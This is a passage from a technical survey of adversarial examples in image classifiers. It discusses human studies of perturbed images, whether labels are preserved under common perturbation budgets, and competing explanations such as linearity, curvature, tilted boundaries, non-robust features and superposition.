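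The changes to the photographs were also large. An L∞ size of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. An L2 size of 6 is more than three times the largest L2 change that a limit of 8/255 allows on these images. It is also about 18 times the average that Carlini and Wagner needed to reach a random target on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits. They also stress that their results do not show that published adversarial examples are visible, because an attack may produce subtle changes even when the limit permits obvious ones.

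Replacing the norm with SSIM, a similarity score with a maximum of 1, does not solve the problem. The score was only 0.36 for a photograph of a horse and a slightly shifted and rotated copy. It was higher for pictures of two different animals (0.89) than for one of those animals with and without random noise (0.77). Sharif and colleagues recommend human studies alongside any such score until someone finds a better one.

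### Does the change sway people's judgement?

Elsayed and colleagues looked for influence by giving people very little time to process each picture. Their 38 participants saw each one for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut short further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons to classify the picture, for example as "cat" or "dog".

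Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations had an L∞ size of 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. They were visible on the screen, but people with unlimited time judged that the pictures still belonged to their original classes. As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength and texture but destroyed its alignment with the picture.

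They found that the adversarial pictures influenced people's choices. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives effect sizes for an experiment with the same design and number of participants. People made more errors with the adversarial version than with the upside-down control, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% interval), an effect of 0.66 standard deviations. The two papers also share several authors, so they are probably not independent evidence on brief viewing.

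The pattern could raise the error rate by covering details people need to tell cats from dogs, without making a cat look like a dog. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, people still made errors on 13.5% of adversarial pictures and 8.9% of controls. The researchers accept that covering useful details may explain part of the effect.

Their next experiments avoided this problem and used smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In two of the three experiments, the photograph showed something else, so its main content could not guide the choice.

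| Photograph altered towards the named class, compared with | Participants | 95% interval for the bias |
|---|---|---|
| The same photograph altered away from that class, which is its true one | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| The same photograph with the perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| The same photograph altered towards a third class | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The bias means that people chose the version networks also favoured roughly 54% to 56% of the time instead of 50%. The effect grew with the budget and appeared for every class tested. It is small but reliable with so many participants, and it does not mean that anyone mistook the photograph for a cat. These figures are averages over the budgets, so they do not give the size of the effect at 2/255.

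*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images was weak and varied greatly between participants and images. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When the experiments controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance.

Veerabadran and colleagues note that many of the images in earlier work of this kind were synthetic or obviously altered. Their mirrored control also makes it less likely that participants guessed from colour, since both versions contain the same added colours. But participants still had to choose between two pictures, so the results measure a weak tendency that would probably never show up if they could name what they saw.

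Whether a perturbation fools people also depends on the network it was computed against. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that perturbations with a small L2 norm can fool people on large photographs. The effect was stronger when the attacked network had been trained to resist attacks, and extra time did not always help people recover the right category. By contrast, Bartoldson and colleagues say, perturbations computed against ordinary networks fool people only under time pressure. The 13.5% and 8.9% error rates suggest a slight effect without time pressure too, although at a budget of 32/255.

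A likely reason is that a robust network ignores most of the faint patterns that fool an ordinary one. An attack then has to change features that people use too, such as the outline of an animal.

### When people change the label of a digit

A perturbation can slightly sway people's judgments without changing the correct label. To find out when the label does change, Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits and asked people to read them. For each digit, their algorithm found the closest training image from another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then changed the digit to resemble that image as closely as the perturbation limit allowed.

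Forty people each read 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new label. The algorithm produced 100 images for each setting, and one of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

| Change | Digits with a new agreed label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% |
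| L∞ of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Careless reading does not explain these results, since everyone who saw them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. (For the L0 images, the paper counts 55 with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement. These add up to 107, so at least one count is wrong.)

At a perturbation size of 0.4, the success rate for changing a digit's label rose from 37% to 88% when a person made the changes instead of the algorithm. The automated figure is therefore closer to a lower bound on the share of digits whose label can change than to an estimate of it. A failed attempt doesn't show that the label can't be changed, just as a failed attack doesn't show that a network is robust.

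Label preservation is a claim about every allowed perturbation, so one clear counterexample refutes it at that budget, even in samples as small as these. Estimating how often it fails takes more images. With 100 images, a result of 21% has a 95% interval of about 14% to 30%, and with 50 images, a result of 88% has an interval of about 76% to 94%. The number of readers also limits precision. Forty people each read 50 altered digits, giving 2,000 answers, so each image had about six readers or fewer if the answers were spread evenly over all the altered images.

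Label changes at 0.3 are compatible with the measurements by Yang and colleagues, who found that training digits of different classes were always at least 0.737 apart. The altered digits are not in the training data, which consists almost entirely of black and white pixels, but a person can also read a 5 drawn partly in grey. Separation between the classes in a dataset therefore does not guarantee that every image near a digit keeps its label.

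*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same research, shows how a model can miss such a change. Suppose a classifier turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white before reading the digit. On a purely black and white image, an L∞ change of 0.4 can raise a black pixel to 0.4 or lower a white one to 0.6. Neither crosses 0.5, so the classifier's answer cannot change. But a person can see grey strokes at 0.4, and a few of them can turn a 1 into a 4, so the step that makes the classifier robust also erases strokes that change the digit.

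### A correct certificate for the wrong answer

Tramèr and colleagues tested the altered digits on a model that another team had certified at an L∞ budget of 0.4. The certificate guarantees 87% robust accuracy on the test digits, measured against the original labels. On the 100 automated images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched those of the human readers on only 63%. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 60%.) On the 50 handmade images, its labels matched the readers' on 12%, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits.

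The proof behind the certificate correctly shows that the model's answer stays the same, but a person has to judge whether it should. The 87% figure therefore does not measure how often the model is right under attack.

Tramèr and colleagues also compared several models on the digits whose labels had changed. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of them, while the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at that budget agreed on none. These percentages are uncertain because there were only about 20 such images. But every defended model did worse than the undefended one under both L0 and L∞.

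Even networks trained to withstand only changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often on these digits than an undefended network did. These networks had therefore learned to ignore some meaningful changes much larger than any they had trained on.

### The ceiling on CIFAR-10

Budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are unusually large, and researchers use them only because digits are simple. The standard test on CIFAR-10 allows 8/255, or about 0.03. Bartoldson and colleagues studied why networks still do poorly on it. They trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset, mostly on artificial images, and used the results to predict how well larger combinations would do. Their best network had 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The robust accuracy was a record in 2024, about three percentage points above the previous one.

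One of their formulas for the loss is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, which leaves E. If the artificial training images were as good as real ones, this remaining loss would correspond to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Even getting there would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The prediction is a long extrapolation, since no network in the study got above 74%.

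To find out what the last 10% consisted of, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. Assuming people would label all the other 7,371 test images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object. The paper's figure of roughly 10% comes from the average number of human mistakes, a looser measure.

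The attack did not cause all of those mistakes, because people also mislabelled some of the 2,629 images in their unattacked form. Their accuracy on the unattacked versions was about 25% higher, which implies roughly 300 to 400 mistakes without any attack, or 3 to 4 of the missing 9.5 percentage points. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and people in the studies by Sharif and colleagues labelled 91% to 93% of unaltered ones correctly. The assumption that people would label all 7,371 other images correctly may therefore be too generous, and true human accuracy on the attacked set may be below 90%.

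Three labellers from the research team are also too few to give a precise ceiling. They knew what the study was about, and other people might distinguish blurred cats from blurred dogs differently. Still, the original label is plainly no longer right for some of the deceptive images, so a budget of 8/255 does not always preserve the label on small photographs.

The 7% failure rate depends on the network under attack as well as on CIFAR-10 and the 8/255 budget. AutoAttack computed these images against an unusually robust network, and the work of Gaziv and colleagues suggests that adversarial examples for such networks mislead people most. An ordinary network makes mistakes after much fainter changes, so attacking one would probably produce fewer invalid images.

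Bartoldson and colleagues recommend removing invalid images from the benchmark. Doing so raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. But the labellers examined only images that the network got wrong, so removing the invalid ones could only raise its score. A fairer correction would also remove images that no longer fit their original label but that the network still classified under it.

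Their further conclusion that perfect robustness on this benchmark is impossible does not follow from the human results. The benchmark compares every answer with the original label. If an attack turns a horse into a dog, a model that still labels the image "horse" gets a point, while a person who sees the dog does not. The certified digit model kept the original label on 96% of images in this way. On CIFAR-10, the distances that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that some classifier could keep every original label at 8/255. A score well above 90% on this benchmark might therefore mean that a model's labels no longer match people's.

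### Small budgets on large images

Defenders of the usual definition can reply that most of this evidence comes from large budgets or tiny pictures. The assumptions hold up much better for small changes to large photographs, where adversarial examples are also easiest to find. In the survey by Redgrave and Czajka, people almost always missed changes of 1/255 to pictures 224 pixels wide. The same paper measured how ordinary networks handle attacks of that size:

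| Images and network | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 224 pixels wide, ResNet-50 | 73.7% | 0.15% | 0% |
| Birds, 224 pixels wide, DenseNet-121 | 76.9% | 0.05% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide, ResNet-18 | 91.7% | 39.2% | 6.5% |

Changing each colour value by a single brightness step made both bird classifiers wrong almost every time. Such a change can hardly turn one species of bird into another, so the basic finding of Szegedy and colleagues does not depend on the disputed perturbation budgets.

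Larger images probably help the attacker because many more tiny changes can add up in a network's scores. Each bird picture has 150,528 colour values, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture. The bird classifiers also had to distinguish 200 species instead of ten broad classes, which may explain part of the difference.

A small perturbation can change the label of even a large image. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a perturbation with a small L2 norm can erase a small object, since only a few pixels have to change. They also cite a pattern with an L∞ size of 16/255 that makes a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, so whether the label stays the same at 16/255 depends on which perturbation the attacker chooses.

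An ordinary network already fails at perturbations of 1/255, so researchers can study its failures without larger ones, and can usually assume that the adversarial examples keep their labels. To compare defended networks that withstand 1/255, they have to use larger perturbations, which can change more of what people see. Researchers therefore need people to check the images when they test highly robust networks.

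## Are non-smooth directions the cause?

Ordinary networks misclassify large photographs after changes of a single brightness step, even though the correct answer is still clear. A common explanation is that the input loss surface is non-smooth in certain directions. On this account, most small changes to a picture hardly affect the loss, but a few raise it sharply. The explanation is ambiguous because "non-smooth" can mean steep or curved. A linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat, can have adversarial examples if steepness is enough, but should have none if they require curvature.

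### Pockets like the rational numbers

Szegedy and colleagues suggested an extreme form of non-smoothness, in which adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set practically never contains one, yet are "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies next to virtually every test image. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier practically never fails a test. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so the minimal distance ρ(x) is always zero.

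No network with continuous logits can behave like this, because almost every image then has some distance, however small, within which the network's prediction stays the same. The analogy can therefore only mean that small regions of error are so widespread that most images have one nearby. Tanay and Griffin object that nobody had explained how training would create such regions, beyond suggesting that deep networks are highly non-linear.

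### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Suppose a score is w·x and an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε. The score changes by

w·r = w₁r₁ + … + w_n r_n

Each term is largest when r_i has the full size ε and the same sign as w_i. The best perturbation is therefore r = ε·sign(w), which raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εan if the average absolute weight is a. This increase grows in proportion to n, the number of input values, even though no value changes by more than ε. With ε = 0.064 and weights of magnitude 0.01, the score rises by 0.5 for an image of 784 pixels and by 96 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values.

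For a network, the same argument applies to the loss if it is nearly linear around x:

loss(x + r) ≈ loss(x) + g·r

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The best perturbation is now r = ε·sign(g), and computing it this way is called the fast gradient sign method. The method needs only one gradient computation, so its success is evidence for the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25. It raised the error rate to 99.9% for a linear softmax classifier and to 89.4% for a maxout network, which is piecewise linear. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

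They also tested whether random noise could replace computed perturbations in training. Training on gradient-sign examples cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with ε or −ε added at random to each pixel left it at 86.2%, and training with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε left it at 90.4%. Such noise changes a weighted sum by zero on average, so it rarely gives the network a harder example to learn from.

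Goodfellow and colleagues thought that resisting attacks would require more non-linear models, which conflicts with the demand for smoothness. Designers choose nearly linear components because these make networks easy to train. But a deep network can in principle keep its score constant around each training image and still score different images differently, which a linear model cannot do.

### Random noise against chosen changes

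The linear explanation also accounts for why random noise has so little effect. In the earlier 784-pixel example, the shortest perturbation that changes the label has length 1.79 and shifts the score by the required 0.5. Random noise of the same length typically shifts the score by only 1/28 as much. If the noise is Gaussian, the shift must reach 28 standard deviations to change the label, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷².

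For a shift of 0.5 to be typical, the noise would have to be √784 = 28 times as long, or about 50. That is longer than the distance between an all-black and an all-white image, which is also 28.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this factor of √n also applies to curved boundaries if they bend gently enough. They also considered an attacker who can search only d randomly chosen dimensions. The distance to the boundary then grows by a factor of about √(n/d), so an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest one.

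They measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary at a given point and stays on one side of it. A flat boundary has room for a ball of any size. For the 1% case, the theorem requires a radius at least about 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary.

In measurements on 1,000 images per network, the perturbations found in random subspaces with 1% of the dimensions were on average 4% longer than predicted for two ImageNet networks, 5% for a digit network and 10% for a CIFAR-10 network. This is strong evidence against small, isolated pockets. A search confined to a random 1% of the dimensions would usually miss such a pocket, so the shortest perturbation it found would be much more than ten times as long as the shortest one in the full space.

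The agreement is only indirect evidence about curvature. Fawzi and colleagues could not compute their curvature measure for real networks, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the input space. The boundaries in these slices were nearly straight except where those of different classes met.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared random perturbations with adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10. They trained one network for each of the 45 pairs of classes and attacked its images. To each image whose label an attack could change, they then applied 2,000 random perturbations at each of 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of the successful attack. Even the longest usually left the label unchanged, although they made an aeroplane hard for a person to recognise. Adding noise during training did little to reduce vulnerability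 to attacks and lowered accuracy considerably.

They explain this with a simple model. Each class fills a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, the centres are 0.1 apart, and the boundary is a flat surface halfway between them. The balls overlap almost completely in two dimensions, but in many dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the plane through its centre, at right angles to the line joining the two centres. With 196,608 dimensions, the size of a colour image 256 pixels wide, their formulas give these results for points spread evenly through the balls:

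- The classifier is right about practically every point.
- A chosen perturbation of length 0.1 changes the label of practically every point.
- A random perturbation of length up to 0.5 leads to a wrong label with a probability below 10⁻⁴⁷.

The model doesn't require curvature, and Sutton and colleagues extend the results to some curved boundaries. But the model doesn't explain why a classifier makes mistakes. Moving one ball by 0.1 towards the other makes them coincide, so each moved point is a typical member of the other class. The classifier's new answer would be correct under a definition based on the true label of x + r.

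### How linear are trained networks?

Carlini and Wagner checked whether the target class's logit changes linearly along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version. For the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the logit's correlation with the distance travelled was above 0.9.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because a curved function can also have a high correlation with a straight line. For example, t³ has a correlation of 0.92 with t between 0 and 1, although its slope rises from 0 to 3. The test also covers only one logit along one path per image, and an optimiser chose the path. The result makes it unlikely that the surface is erratic along those paths, but the surface could still be moderately curved.

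A sharper test compares attacks that take different numbers of steps. For a classifier with a linear score, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so one gradient-sign step is already the best attack and further steps gain nothing. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, made this comparison on a CIFAR-10 network with an L∞ budget of 4/255, before and after a short period of extra training on adversarial examples:

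| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, L∞ version | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The linear approximation is good enough to fool the ordinary network on more than half of the images. It fails on many others where an attack that recomputes the gradient at each step succeeds. The ordinary network is therefore noticeably curved within this perturbation limit.

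The fine-tuned network behaves much more like a linear one, since extra attack steps raise its error rate by only about four percentage points. It still misclassifies 43% of the attacked images, some of which it may have misclassified before the attack. Removing most of the curvature made the network much harder to fool but left many adversarial examples.

### Random networks

The strongest theoretical support for the linear explanation comes from untrained networks. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer, random weights and a single output, whose sign is the label. They scale the input x to a length of √n. With high probability:

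1. The output is at most of order 1.
2. Its gradient has a length of order 1.
3. If the activation function is smooth, the gradient changes by only about 1/√n for each unit of distance, ignoring logarithmic factors.

A step of constant length along the gradient can therefore reverse the sign of the output, while the gradient hardly changes along the way. The step is of order 1/√n relative to the input's length, the same scale as for a linear classifier with random weights.

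ReLU networks need a separate argument because their gradient jumps at creases. The theorem for these networks requires the hidden layer to be somewhat wider than the input but not exponentially wide. Bubeck and colleagues also found experimental support for the same behaviour in deeper random networks.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved a version for any fixed number of layers. If h is the network's output, their proof rests on the condition

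‖∇h(x) − ∇h(x + v)‖ ≪ ‖∇h(x)‖ whenever ‖v‖ is at most about |h(x)|/‖∇h(x)‖

The quantity |h(x)|/‖∇h(x)‖ is the distance at which the output would reach zero if it were exactly linear. The condition requires the gradient to stay almost constant over that distance. Bartlett and colleagues call this a smoothness property, so in their proof smoothness, meaning low curvature, guarantees that an adversarial example exists.

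With a probability of at least 1 − p, a single gradient step then changes the sign, and its size satisfies

‖r‖/‖x‖ ≤ c·√(ln(1/p)/n)

The constant c grows exponentially with the number of layers. The theorem also requires the width of the narrowest layer to exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. Depth has to stay fixed, because a random ReLU network whose depth grows fast enough with n computes an almost constant function, which rules out adversarial examples.

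These results describe what tends to happen as networks grow and don't apply directly to networks of practical size. For one hidden layer, the proof by Bartlett and colleagues sets the minimum width of the narrowest layer by taking a multiple of the logarithm of the largest width and raising it to the power 240. If that multiple is 1 and the largest width is 1,000, the narrowest layer would need more than 10²⁰⁰ units. Bartlett and colleagues did not try to find the best constants.

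Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, removed the upper limit on width by proving only that the network is nearly linear along its gradient, rather than in every direction around x. Daniely and Mehalel have since extended the results to random convolutional networks, as described earlier.

None of these theorems covers trained networks, and training could make a network more curved or change its steepness. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Montanari and Wu cite a proof that some trained two-layer networks are vulnerable too, but it applies only when the number of training examples is far smaller than the square root of the input dimension, which is 28 for 784-pixel images.

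### Does the number of pixels matter?

Tanay and Griffin challenged the claim that more dimensions make classifiers more vulnerable. The change in score, w·r, grows with the number of pixels, but the score itself, w·x, may grow just as fast, in which case the perturbation needed per pixel stays the same. To test this, they enlarged digits from 28 to 200 pixels on each side and trained linear classifiers to distinguish 3s from 7s. Fooling the classifiers on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Per pixel, these are almost the same (0.16 and 0.155), although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

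Whether the score keeps pace depends on how closely the weights match the image. Suppose the 784-pixel classifier, with its score of 0.5, grows to 150,528 inputs, 192 times as many, and the weights keep their size:

| Relation between weights and image | New score | Change needed per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Weights follow the pattern in the image | 96 | 0.064 |
| Weights are unrelated to the image | about 7 | about 0.005 |

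In the first case, every added pixel contributes to the score, as in the enlarged digits. In the second, the contributions mostly cancel, so the score grows only as √n while the effect of a chosen perturbation grows as n. Random networks belong to the second case, so the required change is little more than one brightness step.

Tanay and Griffin also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100-by-100-pixel image is random noise, and the right half is either black or white. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise and use the whole right half. Following its gradient to the boundary turns the right half grey, and going farther produces a genuine image of the other class. Near-linearity therefore isn't enough to produce adversarial examples. The boundary must also lie close to the images, in a direction that people regard as irrelevant.

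### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin argue that the class boundary lies close to the images because it is tilted. Training images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes well within that part but tilt so far outside it that it passes close to every image.

Two numbers are enough to show this. Suppose the first is always 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the second varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001. A classifier uses the sign of the score x₁ + T·x₂:

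| T | Typical distance to the boundary | Angle of tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0° |
| 10 | 0.10 | 84.3° |
| 100 | 0.01 | 89.4° |

All three classifiers are practically perfect on this data, because even at T = 100 the second number typically changes the score by only 0.1. But at T = 100, an attacker can change the label by deliberately raising or lowering the second number by a little over 0.01. The boundary is a straight line in every row.

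The angle here is between the classifier's weights and those of a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average is closer. Tanay and Griffin found that a strong penalty on large weights (regularisation) shrinks this angle, while a weak one lets the boundary tilt to fit the training data. This agrees with the weight-decay results of Szegedy and colleagues, whose most strongly penalised linear classifier took the largest perturbations to fool.

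The evidence comes from linear classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin acknowledge that their account greatly simplifies deep networks. Leaving the region of real images also can't fully explain adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Stutz and colleagues that found them within that region too.

### What curvature adds

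Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked out how slope and curvature combine. Let c be the amount by which the loss has to rise before the label changes, G the length of its gradient at x and ν its largest curvature in any direction. If a quadratic function describes the loss near x, the minimal distance is at least

(G/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1)

This is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. As ν approaches zero, it approaches c/G, the distance for a linear loss. With c = 1, the formula gives these values:

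| Slope G | Curvature ν | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.07 |

Either a steep slope or strong curvature can bring the decision boundary close to an input. This explains how Goodfellow and colleagues can attribute adversarial examples to linearity while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues find that more linear networks are more robust. Reducing the curvature moves the boundary farther away if the slope stays the same, but a steep linear function is still easy to attack.

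To test whether lower curvature itself causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on changes in the gradient near each training image, and without adversarial examples. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of PGD:

| Training | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% |
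| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.7% |

The penalty achieves most of the gain from adversarial training, so curvature matters in real networks. But the experiment doesn't completely separate curvature from steepness, because a network can also reduce changes in its gradient by making the whole gradient smaller.

Curvature of the loss is also different from curvature of the decision boundary. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, but its cross-entropy loss is curved because of the softmax. In the 784-pixel example, the loss has a curvature of about 0.02 at the boundary. Multiplying the weights and the constant b by 10 raises this to about 2 without changing the boundary or any minimal distance.

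Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that, in general, how easily an attacker can fool a classifier depends on the distance to the boundary, not on the boundary's shape, but that in real networks the most curved directions tend to be the vulnerable ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this alignment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the most curved direction. It averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

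*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) found that the boundary near natural images is flat in most directions and significantly curved in only a few, and that different images share these curved directions. This helps to explain universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on most images. A perturbation parallel to a flat boundary never reaches it, but the same perturbation can reach a boundary that curves towards the image. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) found that universal perturbations lie along these shared directions, even though the algorithm that computes them does not look for curvature.

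Universal perturbations don't require curvature either. A nearly linear network has almost the same gradient everywhere, so a perturbation that works for one image tends to work for others. Bubeck and colleagues note that their proof for random ReLU networks also works with the same direction for every input.

Steepness, by contrast, follows from the minimal distance and the margin. If the margin falls from M to zero over a distance of ρ(x), its average slope is M/ρ(x), and somewhere the slope must be at least that large. The ordinary ResNet-56 from earlier had a margin of 10.2 that vanished within about 0.07, so the slope must reach at least 146 somewhere along that path. A random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically has only about 1/55 of the steepest slope. If "non-smooth in certain directions" means steep, it is therefore true of any network with a large margin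 and nearby adversarial examples. But this restates the phenomenon, and the cause has to be whatever makes the network steep in directions that people ignore.

### The other loss surface

Some papers on adversarial training also describe a non-smooth loss surface, but that surface is the loss as a function of the network's parameters. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, give an example with one input, x = 1, one parameter θ and the loss ln(1 + exp(θx)). An attacker may change x by up to 0.6. The worst input is 0.4 when θ is negative and 1.6 when θ is positive, so as θ rises through zero, the slope of the loss with respect to θ jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. If the attacker may change x by up to 1.2, the slope jumps from −0.1 to 1.1.

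Liu and colleagues concluded that such jumps make adversarial training harder, especially with large budgets. In *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021), Kanai, Yamada and colleagues found a gap in the general argument. The argument allows the worst input to jump after any tiny change in the parameters, ignoring how that input depends on them. For a linear classifier with an L2 budget, the worst input moves continuously around a sphere, so the loss is smooth as long as the weights stay away from zero. With an L∞ budget, the worst input sits at a corner of a box and jumps to another corner whenever a weight changes sign.

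According to Kanai and colleagues, flattening the loss as a function of the input can make it less smooth as a function of the parameters. This is probably because when the loss has a broad, flat peak over the allowed inputs, a small change in the parameters can move its highest point a long way.

The problem is worse under L0. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained CIFAR-10 networks to withstand changes to 20 pixels. One method reached 36.2% robust accuracy when trained with a 20-step attack, but 0% with a one-step attack. They attribute part of the failure to a rougher parameter surface. These findings help explain why robust networks are hard to train, but they can't explain why adversarial examples exist, since networks trained without any attack have them too.

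### Causes in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the steep directions to the data. They argue that images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it, so a network learns non-robust features too.

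"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which researchers altered training images so that a network assigned them another class, then relabelled the images with that class. The new labels looked wrong to a person, yet a new network trained only on these images classified unaltered test images well. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help predict the class in ordinary images. This also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since different networks trained on similar data learn the same patterns.

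The data explanation is compatible with near-linearity, as Montanari and Wu observe. A network can respond almost linearly to a non-robust feature. But the random-network theorems involve no training data, so a nearby input can have a different label even without non-robust features. Montanari and Wu also discuss explanations based on isoperimetry, the property behind the law of robustness. If the inputs have this property and both labels are reasonably common, most inputs lie close to the boundary. This explains why adversarial examples are common, but not why one gradient step finds them so easily.

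*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes calling these patterns "features". Ilyas and colleagues tested the patterns' usefulness only in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled images. The 2023 paper extends the comparison to self-supervised learning, which needs no labels, and argues that a pattern must be useful in more than one kind of training to count as a real feature of the data.

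*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) divides adversarial examples into those that use non-robust features of the data and "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights. The tilted classifier can illustrate both. Its large weight T is a bug if the second number is pure noise, but if that number is slightly higher on average in one class, it is a non-robust feature that can help the classifier predict the class. The boundary can be the same in both cases, so we can't identify the cause from its geometry alone.

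In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) look for a cause in superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Suppose a network stores three concepts as arrows in a plane, 120° apart, and measures each concept by how far its internal state extends along that arrow. Adding 0.2 of the second concept and 0.2 of the third lowers the measurement of the first by 0.2, because each contributes −0.1. In a network with thousands of concepts, an attacker can combine many such small effects, much as in the linear explanation.

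Stevinson and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition in artificial tasks and found that superposition was enough to make networks vulnerable. Networks trained on similar data also developed similar patterns of interference, which gives another explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The researchers present superposition as an addition to explanations based on data and architecture.

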